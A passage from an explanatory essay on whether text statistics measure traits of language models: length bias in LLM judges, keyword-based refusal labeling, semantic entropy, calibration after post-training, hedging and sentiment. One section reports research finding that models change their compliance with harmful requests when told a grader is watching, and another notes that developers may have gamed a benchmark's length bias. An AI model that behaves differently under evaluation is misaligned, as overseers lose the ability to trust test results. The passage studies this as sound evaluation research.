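Length explains many of the differences in score, which can't be due to quality because every essay was nonsense. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the score and word count of each essay. Of the 21 essays with 950 words or more, 14 got a 6, compared with two of the 17 shorter ones. Only the four shortest essays got a 4.

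The test makers largely conceded that e-rater scored nonsense essays too highly. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 100,000 nonsense essays with BABEL and found that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version gave some of them lower scores, but these were "still much higher than deserved". E-rater combines its measures in a linear regression, so rare words keep raising the score even when they are rarer than any a real student would use.

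The same excess makes BABEL essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's measures, and it separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error in a test set of 41,260. It flagged fewer than 100 of more than 430,000 real exam essays, and human readers had given nearly all of those the lowest mark or judged them unscorable. Cahill and colleagues also point out that in high-stakes exams a human reads the essay as well as e-rater, and another human reviews large disagreements.

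Perelman replies that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", since nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorize long words and pad their paragraphs. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In an earlier ETS experiment, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90% of scores unchanged. But e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher than human readers did, on average, and ETS researchers suggested that passages memorized at coaching schools might be one reason. The GRE's human reader limits the effect of inflated e-rater scores, but Perelman is right that e-rater's score alone doesn't measure writing.

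The fourth premise failed again, this time because writers had a reason to write for the score. Long words were correlated with good writing among students who were writing for a reader. Perelman compares this to a house with a large library, whose owner is probably well read, although interior decorators can buy books by the foot. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the general law that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) opens with this law in its critique of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The paper argues that some companies' greater access to the site's data lets them overfit their models to the ranking.

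### Length as a stand-in for answer quality

AlpacaEval, a popular chatbot benchmark, unintentionally measured answer length as part of its score. A chatbot answers 805 instructions, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The score is the chatbot's win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its concise answers won 22.9% of the time against its ordinary answers, while its detailed answers won 64.3% of the time.

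That 41-point swing is as large as the gap between this model and the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 9.2% against the baseline's 50%. Some of the swing may be fair, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. But one sentence in the prompt changed the score as much as a large difference in ability did, which contradicts the third premise, that nothing else moves the statistic as much as the trait.

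Dubois and colleagues corrected the scores with a regression that predicts the judge's choice between model $m$ and baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta/\sigma)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so lengthening an already long answer has little effect. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose two models are equally good, $\phi$ is 1, and one model's answers are longer by one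 standard deviation. The length term is then 0.76, which gives the wordier model a win rate of 68%, compared with 50% when the term is removed.

With this correction, the GPT-4 model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Chatbot Arena is an imperfect criterion, however, because length also influences its voters. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the site's ranking model and found that length had the largest effect of any style feature. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The better agreement that Dubois and colleagues found suggests that length influenced their LLM judge more than it influences people, but doesn't show that the corrected score is free of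 length bias. Li and colleagues also warn that a longer answer can be better, for example because it explains its reasoning, and the correction then removes some of the credit it deserves.

Such corrections are now common. The site, now called Arena, publishes four of its leaderboards with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the controls to emoji and sentiment. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

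Recent studies disagree about whether LLM judges still favor long answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on ordinary pairs of answers and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded about 0.01. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was the other padded to nearly three times its length. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

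Soumik's design is the better test of length bias, even with so few pairs, because it changes the length and tries to keep the content the same. In ordinary pairs, quality and length vary together. If the longer answers tend to be better, even a fair judge should favor them somewhat, so a near-zero correlation between length and preference is hard to interpret. The results for GPT-4o also depend on the data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, suggests that GPT-4o may favor the longer answer when people chose the shorter.

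Formatting now seems to be a bigger problem than length. When the content was the same, four of Soumik's five judges strongly favored answers with headings, bold type and lists over plain prose, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. An evaluator who corrected only for length would miss this. (Length also distorts some measures of a model's uncertainty.)

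### Refusal and compliance judged by keywords

Safety researchers often need to know whether a model complied with a harmful request. One easy method is to search its answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". This wrongly counts an answer as a refusal if it apologizes and then gives the instructions anyway. It can also wrongly count an answer as compliance if it refuses in unusual words, or if it is vague and neither refuses nor helps.

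Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, show how much can depend on how answers are labeled. They gave 35 open models harmful requests, both in their original form and under four framings, such as a statement that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the response. They labeled the answers with both a keyword rule and an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-nano. The table gives the average compliance rate under each.

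| Framing | LLM judge | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Academic standard | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Structured deception | 18.1% | 19.6% |

Testing 35 models under four framings gives 140 possible effects. After correction for the number of tests, one effect was significant under the keyword rule and 21 were significant under the judge. Some individual models also showed large effects that are not visible in the averages. According to the judge, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B, and telling models that the situation was real or that a grader would assess them lowered it by up to 44 points.

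The row for the original requests is the most worrying for anyone who relies on keywords, because the two methods agree there to within 0.1 points. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would have concluded that the keyword rule worked, but it detected almost none of the drop that the judge found under the other framings. If the judge is right, the second premise failed, because the models' behavior changed without a matching change in the statistic.

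The judge may be wrong, though. Nayan and colleagues also ran harmless prompts in identical form under different conditions, and the results differed by only 0.14 points on average. This shows that the procedure adds little noise, but a judge can be consistently wrong. For example, if the judge read the framing along with the answer, a line about a grader could have made it stricter. The framing can't affect the keyword rule in this way, because the rule is applied only to the answer. People could check the judge by labeling a sample of the answers on which the two methods disagree, without seeing the framing.

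The results of Norman and colleagues show why such checks are necessary. One of their judges, Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the test, but in about 69% of comparisons it favored the answer in one particular position. Raw agreement with human labels can also mislead. If models comply with 18% of requests, a judge that labels every answer "did not comply" is right 82% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance:

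$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judge and the human labels match, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would match by chance, given how often each label occurs. For the useless judge both are 0.82, so kappa is 0. The judge with the highest kappa on ordinary answer pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched human preferences 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes.

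### Failures of definition, confounding, population and incentive

The keyword rule failed because it defined refusal as the use of certain phrases, which more data would not have fixed. Faulty definitions like this are the easiest failures to find, because an evaluator only has to read some of the answers and compare them with their labels.

AlpacaEval's win rate depended on the length of a model's answers as well as their quality. Changing the length of one model's answers revealed this confounding, but comparing more chatbots would not have revealed it if the better ones also wrote more. Evaluators can adjust statistically for a confounder such as length, but only if someone has thought to measure it.

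Perplexity failed as a proxy when the population of writers changed. The detectors did well on the American essays, but their makers could not have learned from those essays that the detectors would do poorly on the TOEFL writers' essays. An evaluator who applies a statistic to a new group needs labeled examples from that group and may need a new cutoff.

Failures that arise when writers have an incentive to game the score are the hardest to foresee. E-rater did agree with human readers on essays written in good faith, and a larger sample of such essays would only have confirmed this. To find the weakness in advance, someone has to try to cheat the score, as Perelman did.

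One statistic can fail in more than one way. Length began as a confounder in AlpacaEval, which then gave developers a reason to make their chatbots wordy. When Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, open models trained on human feedback fell furthest, which fits the suspicion that some developers had exploited the bias. Even without intending to cheat, a company could similarly retrain its chatbot until the warm-word count falls, yet the chatbot might still give in whenever a user objects.

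## Confidence: predictable wording, likely correctness and expressed certainty

Text statistics have a better chance of measuring confidence than any other trait, because evaluators can check the probabilities a model assigns against whether its answers are right. But people use "confidence" to mean three things. Predictable wording means the model gave high probability to the words it used, which perplexity and token entropy measure. Likely correctness is the chance that the answer is right. Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds, as in "It's definitely Canberra" compared with "I think it's Canberra".

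Predictable wording, likely correctness and expressed certainty can each be high or low regardless of the other two. A model trained to open every answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but" will give those words a probability close to 1. The wording is predictable even though it expresses uncertainty, and the answer that follows may be right or wrong.

### Many wordings, one meaning

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times for the capital of France and gets ten differently worded answers, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Nine of them mean Paris and one means Lyon. If every wording counts as a separate outcome, each has a share of 1/10 and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If answers with the same meaning count as one outcome, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1:

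$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy over wordings would also be 3.32 bits if the ten answers named ten different cities. It therefore can't distinguish a model that nearly always gives the same answer from one that guesses. The perplexity of a single answer has a similar problem, because a model with many good ways to say "Paris" gives each of them a low probability.

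Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the entropy over meanings to detect confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so the model may answer differently if asked again. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

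The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Have a language model check whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If both do, they go in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities.

In symbols, with $p(s)$ for the probability of a sampled answer $s$ and $c$ for a group of answers with one meaning:

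$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c), \qquad P(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in c} p(s)}{\sum_s p(s)}$$

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can replace $P(c)$, as in the Paris example. This version worked about as well.

In 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The improvement came from interpreting the answers to group them by meaning, so semantic entropy is not a surface text statistic. The grouping can also go wrong. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to "1998" and others to "1 October 1998", the method put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

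Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a chatbot is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had always answered "Canberra". Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not detect such consistent errors or answers that systematically mislead the user.

### Recent tests of error detection

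Later studies differ on whether semantic entropy does better than plain perplexity. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers. The ten-sample rows come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) and are averages over three sets of factual questions. The five-sample rows come from *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and are averages over eight question sets, including multiple choice and reading comprehension.

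| Model | Samples per question | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 0.570 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.760 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 0.712 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.666 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5 | 0.672 | 0.587 |

Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies with similar results for perplexity, so the disagreement is mostly about semantic entropy. The number of samples may explain part of it. With five samples, the version of semantic entropy that counts answers can take only seven values, while ten samples allow about forty. The questions also matter, because when the answer is a single letter or a phrase copied from a passage, there are few alternative wordings to group, and semantic entropy loses its main advantage.

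*OpenHalDet* reports hundreds of AUROCs, many of them barely above 0.50 but none below it. Chance alone should have put some of the weakest detectors below 0.50, so the scoring may have reversed any detector that ranked answers in the wrong direction. This calls for caution because someone using a detector on new answers has to know its direction in advance.

Perplexity also detected errors better in some tasks than in others. Li and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.83 for spotting bad calls to software tools, but only 0.54 to 0.64 for spotting false statements in summaries. A summary can be worded in many acceptable ways, and most of its words have little to do with whether it is accurate.

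### Calibration before and after post-training

An AUROC doesn't give the chance that a particular answer is wrong. For that, the scores have to be calibrated: of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

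Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, while 40 answers have an average confidence of 0.5 and 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

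Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer to questions of some kind, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would make the model better at predicting text, and training tends to find such easy improvements. The argument requires that the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing.

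Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, reduced each to its core meaning, and took the share of the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size, but base models that reasoned step by step about math problems were not. On grade-school problems they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but a large share of the samples differed from it.

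Post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, often makes it overconfident, and the effect depends on the training method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but further training on pairs of better and worse answers left the model badly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same difference in Qwen3 4B with identical data, although the "worse" answer to each trivia or math question was blank, unlike in ordinary preference data. Rewarding a model for correct answers can also worsen calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training made Qwen3 8B more accurate at math but raised its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

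Part of the reason may be how developers score models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about perplexity. The study tested five base models and their chatbot versions on about 22,000 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is one divided by the perplexity. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 (a perplexity of about 1.05 or less) became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Qwen3 8B, their number rose from 50 to 1,768, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.042 to 0.400.

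Those multiples overstate the change for someone relying on the scores, because right answers above the cutoff also became more common. In Qwen3 8B they rose from 1,885 to 5,140, so the share of errors among answers above the cutoff rose about tenfold, from 2.6% to 25.6%, rather than 35-fold. In the other four pairs, the share of errors rose from 3 or 4% to between 10% and 25%.

The chatbots' low-perplexity answers were still more likely to be right. The Qwen3 8B chatbot was right on 38% of all questions but on 74% of those where its confidence was above the cutoff. Sorting answers by that one cutoff gives an AUROC of 0.74. Post-training had ruined the score's calibration, but the score could still help rank answers by risk of error.

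Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format of the prompts, but their counts give only mixed support for this. When they removed the chat formatting, about half of the added confident errors disappeared in Mistral 7B, two-thirds in Qwen3 8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. Changing only the prompt's formatting can therefore greatly change the number of confident errors the same model makes.

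Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in chatbots. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Farquhar and colleagues, who got 0.78 to 0.81 for every model family they tested, all of them instruction-tuned. The choice of answers may explain the difference. When Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors, the chatbot kept producing the same wrong name in 68% of them, and semantic entropy can't detect such errors. If the 0.51 comes mainly from answers selected for high confidence, it is weak evidence of how the method performs on ordinary ones.

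In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 answers to science and math questions from up to 20 models. When asked to pick an option, many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Among models that reason before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept some probability on other options.

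*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar collapse in answers sampled after reasoning, where the token stating the final decision nearly always had a probability close to 1. This is probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer, and the token only repeats it. The token's probability measures how well the decision follows from the preceding text, which may be wrong.

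In the Müller study, the best measure of confidence was agreement among the final answers of repeated attempts. Nakkiran and colleagues found that chatbots are often miscalibrated even when confidence is measured this way. These findings may not conflict, because one of the main measures that Müller and colleagues report is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be close to 1 for a model that is overconfident throughout. Müller and colleagues also prompted the model to judge each option separately, which is a different task from answering an open question.

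### When the detector and the answer key share a bias

An error detector's AUROC depends on the method that labels answers as right or wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that answer length can influence both the detector and the labels, which makes some detectors look much better than they are.

The simplest detector in their study is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities:

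$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x)$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so it cannot rise as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. The longer answer looks much less certain, although the model gave every token the same probability. Perplexity corrects for the number of tokens but still depends on wording, because the extra words in a full sentence can be easier or harder to predict than the name that answers the question.

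Many studies label answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. A common score, ROUGE-L F1, is based on the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. It combines precision (the shared words as a fraction of the answer) with recall (the shared words as a fraction of the reference). If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its score is 2/7, or about 0.29. This correct answer counts as wrong under either of the common cutoffs, 0.3 and 0.5.

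Four answers illustrate the combined effect of both biases. One is short and right, one short and wrong, one long and right, and one long and wrong. A detector that uses only length rates the two short answers as equally certain and the two long ones as equally uncertain. With correct labels, its AUROC is 0.5, because among the four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, it rates the right answer as more certain in one, less certain in one and equally certain in two. If the overlap score marks the long right answer as wrong, only the short right answer is still labeled right. The detector rates it as more certain than both long answers and as certain as the short wrong one, so its AUROC rises to 0.83, although it has no information about correctness.

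Random labeling errors do less harm. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's score, the result that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but the better detector still ranks first. When the errors depend on length, each detector's measured AUROC shifts by a different amount, and a worse detector can score higher than a better one.

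Santilli and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. They tested eight ways of measuring uncertainty on four question sets with four models, and found that the rankings changed depending on which of seven methods they used to label the answers. Under most scores based on word overlap or on similarity between numerical representations of the texts, answer length alone was competitive with dedicated uncertainty measures. When language models judged the answers, length came last. The positions of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also changed considerably.

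Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers to decide which labels to trust. The language-model judges agreed best with the raters, followed by ROUGE-L recall, which ignores the length of the answer. However, a model can get a high recall score by listing several answers of which one is right. Santilli and colleagues also warn that a judge may share other biases with a detector. For example, an assured writing style could raise both a model's stated confidence and the judge's rating of its answer.

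*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the labels can affect the results. For Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with overlap labels and 0.584 with labels from a language-model judge. (The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower score; relative to the higher one, it is 31%.) The study also found that the mean and standard deviation of answer length could rival semantic entropy. Unlike the length of a single answer, the standard deviation requires several answers to the same question, so it may reflect some of the disagreement between them.

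### Hedges

Hedges such as "probably" and "I'm fairly certain", which linguists call epistemic markers, are easier to measure than probabilities because the evaluator needs only the text of one answer. They could be informative even if a model used them differently from people. For example, if a model's answers with "fairly certain" were right 80% of the time on every kind of question, an evaluator could learn to read the phrase as an 80% chance of being right.

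Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether the phrases models use to express certainty or doubt predict their accuracy. They studied seven models on seven question sets in subjects such as math, medicine and law. For each phrase, they computed the accuracy of the answers that contained it, then used that figure to predict accuracy on other questions. The average calibration error was 8.2% on new questions from the same set and 17.7% on questions from a different set. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage instead, the error was 16.6%, so the phrases were better calibrated than percentages within a question set but slightly worse across sets.

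The ranking of markers by accuracy did not transfer well either. If "almost certainly" goes with higher accuracy than "probably" in medicine, it should in law too, but the average rank correlation between question sets was only 0.21, and the best model reached 0.37. The accuracy of answers with a given marker mostly followed the difficulty of the questions, with an average correlation of 0.76. A model that used the markers consistently would say "fairly certain" less often on hard questions and be about as accurate when it did.

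Accuracy may be an unfair criterion, since a model can be consistently sure of something false. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) therefore compared uncertainty markers with how consistently a model answers. They sampled further answers to the same question and had a language model count how many contradicted the original sentence. If two of ten do, the confidence in that sentence is 0.8. A marker's "marker internal confidence" is the average of these values over all sentences that contain it.

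They computed this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. A marker's average confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences from the same question set with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, and from other sets with an error of 0.12 to 0.29. Most markers went with similar levels of confidence, which makes the smaller errors easier to achieve. Within a question set, the standard deviation across markers was between 8% and 29% of the mean. It was 8% for the two Gemini 3 models, which also had the smallest within-set errors. For these two models, an evaluator who ignored the markers and always assumed average confidence might do nearly as well.

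Liu and Cohan initially counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. With it included, the order of the markers seemed much more stable than in the 2025 study, and the rank correlation between question sets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. The table shows the results for five models without this marker.

| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
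| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

In most of these models, the difference between hedging and not hedging is much more stable across subjects than the difference between phrases such as "probably" and "I think". Giving each phrase its own weight would therefore add little to a simple count of hedges.

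Even a simple count of hedges has less support than these results suggest, because Liu and Cohan instructed the models to use a marker when uncertain. Without that instruction, the number of hedges may depend mainly on the style a company trained into its chatbot. Instructions can also change what the hedges mean. When Liu and Cohan told Llama 3.1 8B that it had good access to its own uncertainty, the spread in confidence between its markers fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

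Stated percentages don't clearly solve the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that chatbots' stated percentages are better calibrated than their token probabilities but still tend to be overconfident. Müller and colleagues found that chatbots mostly chose from a few high numbers, which had no relation to accuracy on long answers. In *OpenHalDet*, stated confidence detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.68, lower than perplexity's for all four models.

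### Which premises hold

The premise that the trait changes the text holds for errors a model makes when it has no settled answer, because its probabilities then spread over several candidates and its answers vary. But when a model consistently favors a wrong answer, the text can be as predictable as a correct one, and no statistic computed from that text alone could reveal the error.

Perplexity reflects some of the change, so it is a better indicator of confidence than a count of warm words is of sycophancy. AUROCs of about 0.57 to 0.76 on questions are above chance, but filtering answers with signals in this range would still let many errors through. Average entropy over a long answer has weaker support because most of the tokens are unrelated to the claim in question. The best-supported hedging signal is whether the model hedges at all.

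For every measure here, something else moves the statistic at least as much as the disposition it is meant to indicate. Length changes sequence probability, free choice of wording changes perplexity, and a line in the prompt changes hedging. In all five model pairs that Huang and colleagues tested, post-training made wrong answers with very low perplexity at least ten times as common. An evaluator can reduce these influences by holding the model, prompt format and type of answer fixed.

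Under those conditions, the relation can be stable enough to use. An evaluator could rank one chatbot's short factual answers by perplexity and have a person check the least predictable ones, after confirming on labeled answers of the same kind that the ranking works. But a perplexity of 1.05 would not mean a 95% chance of being right for any of the chatbots that Huang and colleagues tested, and a cutoff chosen for one model may not suit another.

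## Emotional tone and the internal states behind behavior

Suppose an insurance clerk writes to a customer, "We regret that the fire left your family terrified." The tone is formal and polite, and the emotion described is the family's terror. The clerk may be bored, and the boredom may be why the next letter goes to the wrong address. A sentiment score counts "regret" and "terrified" as negative words, but it does not measure the boredom, which, unlike the tone or the family's terror, affects what the clerk does next.

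A language model's counterpart to the clerk's boredom is an internal state, a pattern in the model's activations that changes what it does next. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Unlike a disposition, a state comes and goes, and it may help trigger the disposition.

### Sentiment counts on human text

Sentiment counts can misclassify words even in human text, where they ought to work best because people's emotions affect what they write. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) first used a popular Harvard word list, developed for psychology and sociology, to count negative words in 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are usually neutral in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "liability" and "vice" (as in "vice-president"), made up 73.8% of the words counted as negative.

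Some of these errors are systematic, because a high count of negative words can reflect a company's industry rather than its tone. "Mine" accounted for over a quarter of the negative words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, a silver mining company, and "cancer" was the tenth most common negative word among drug companies.

Loughran and McDonald made a list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance, such as "felony" and "restated". They tested whether each list predicted a company's share returns, relative to the market, over the four days from the filing date. A higher proportion of words from the finance list was associated with lower returns (t = −2.64, where values beyond about ±2 are statistically significant). The Harvard list had no significant relation to returns (t = −1.35), although the two proportions correlated at 0.70.

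Even the finance list predicted very little. A proportion of negative words one standard deviation higher predicted a return about 0.11 percentage points lower, while returns had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The Harvard list also did about as well as the finance list (t = −3.16, against −3.11) once Loughran and McDonald used TF-IDF weights, because a few very common words had caused much of its earlier weakness. Share returns are also an indirect criterion, since they reflect how investors react to a report and not how its writers felt. Those writers choose their words carefully, and companies often put bad news in positive words, as in "did not benefit". Loughran and McDonald think this is why lists of positive words had been of little use in earlier finance research.

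Word counts can even correlate with the opposite of what they are meant to measure. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.7 million survey responses from 1,208 US counties. Life satisfaction was lower in counties whose tweets had more words from LIWC's positive-emotion list (r = −0.21). LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words that people had rated from sad to happy, had a slightly stronger negative correlation with life satisfaction (r = −0.27). Words from the negative-emotion lists correlated with lower life satisfaction, as expected.

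Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of the positive words that LIWC counted. People in poorer and less happy counties used these three words more. When Jaidka and colleagues removed them, LIWC's correlation with reported happiness went from −0.13 to +0.13, which has the right sign but is still weak.

Models that learned directly from county tweets and survey answers did much better, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. A model that used only word counts from 73 LIWC lists, with learned weights, did nearly as well. But these models may not be measuring emotion. Words such as "taxes" and "mortgages" predicted higher well-being because they are signs of prosperity. Income and education together correlated at 0.59 with life satisfaction, and controlling for them greatly reduced most of the language correlations. On Borsboom's causal account, a model that relies on signs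 of prosperity predicts well-being without measuring it.

The counts are also weak indicators for individuals, which differences between regions can't explain. Among 2,321 Facebook users, LIWC's positive words correlated at only 0.04 with well-being, and the trained models' correlations stayed below 0.25. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) found correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 between emotion words and measured emotion in 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users.

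Results for changes within one person are mixed. *Tracking Within-Person Emotion Fluctuations through Everyday Spoken Language* (Sun, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) compared the speech of 176 people with their self-reported emotions and concluded that the results call the validity of LIWC's emotion lists into question. But *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity* found consistent links in patients with depression, with standardized coefficients between 0.09 and 0.28 in absolute value. Emotion words seem to carry some information about how a speaker feels, but too little to judge one person's mood from a sample of text.

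### Emotion vectors in Claude

A model's answers can't show how it represents emotions. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), a small Llama model had to name the emotion in "Btw–I love your flair!", which human annotators had labeled "love". It answered "Positive Emotional State". The model may not distinguish love from other pleasant emotions, or it may distinguish them internally and use a broader label.

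Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, therefore examined the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, 12 on each of 100 topics. They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion $e$ is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions:

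$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

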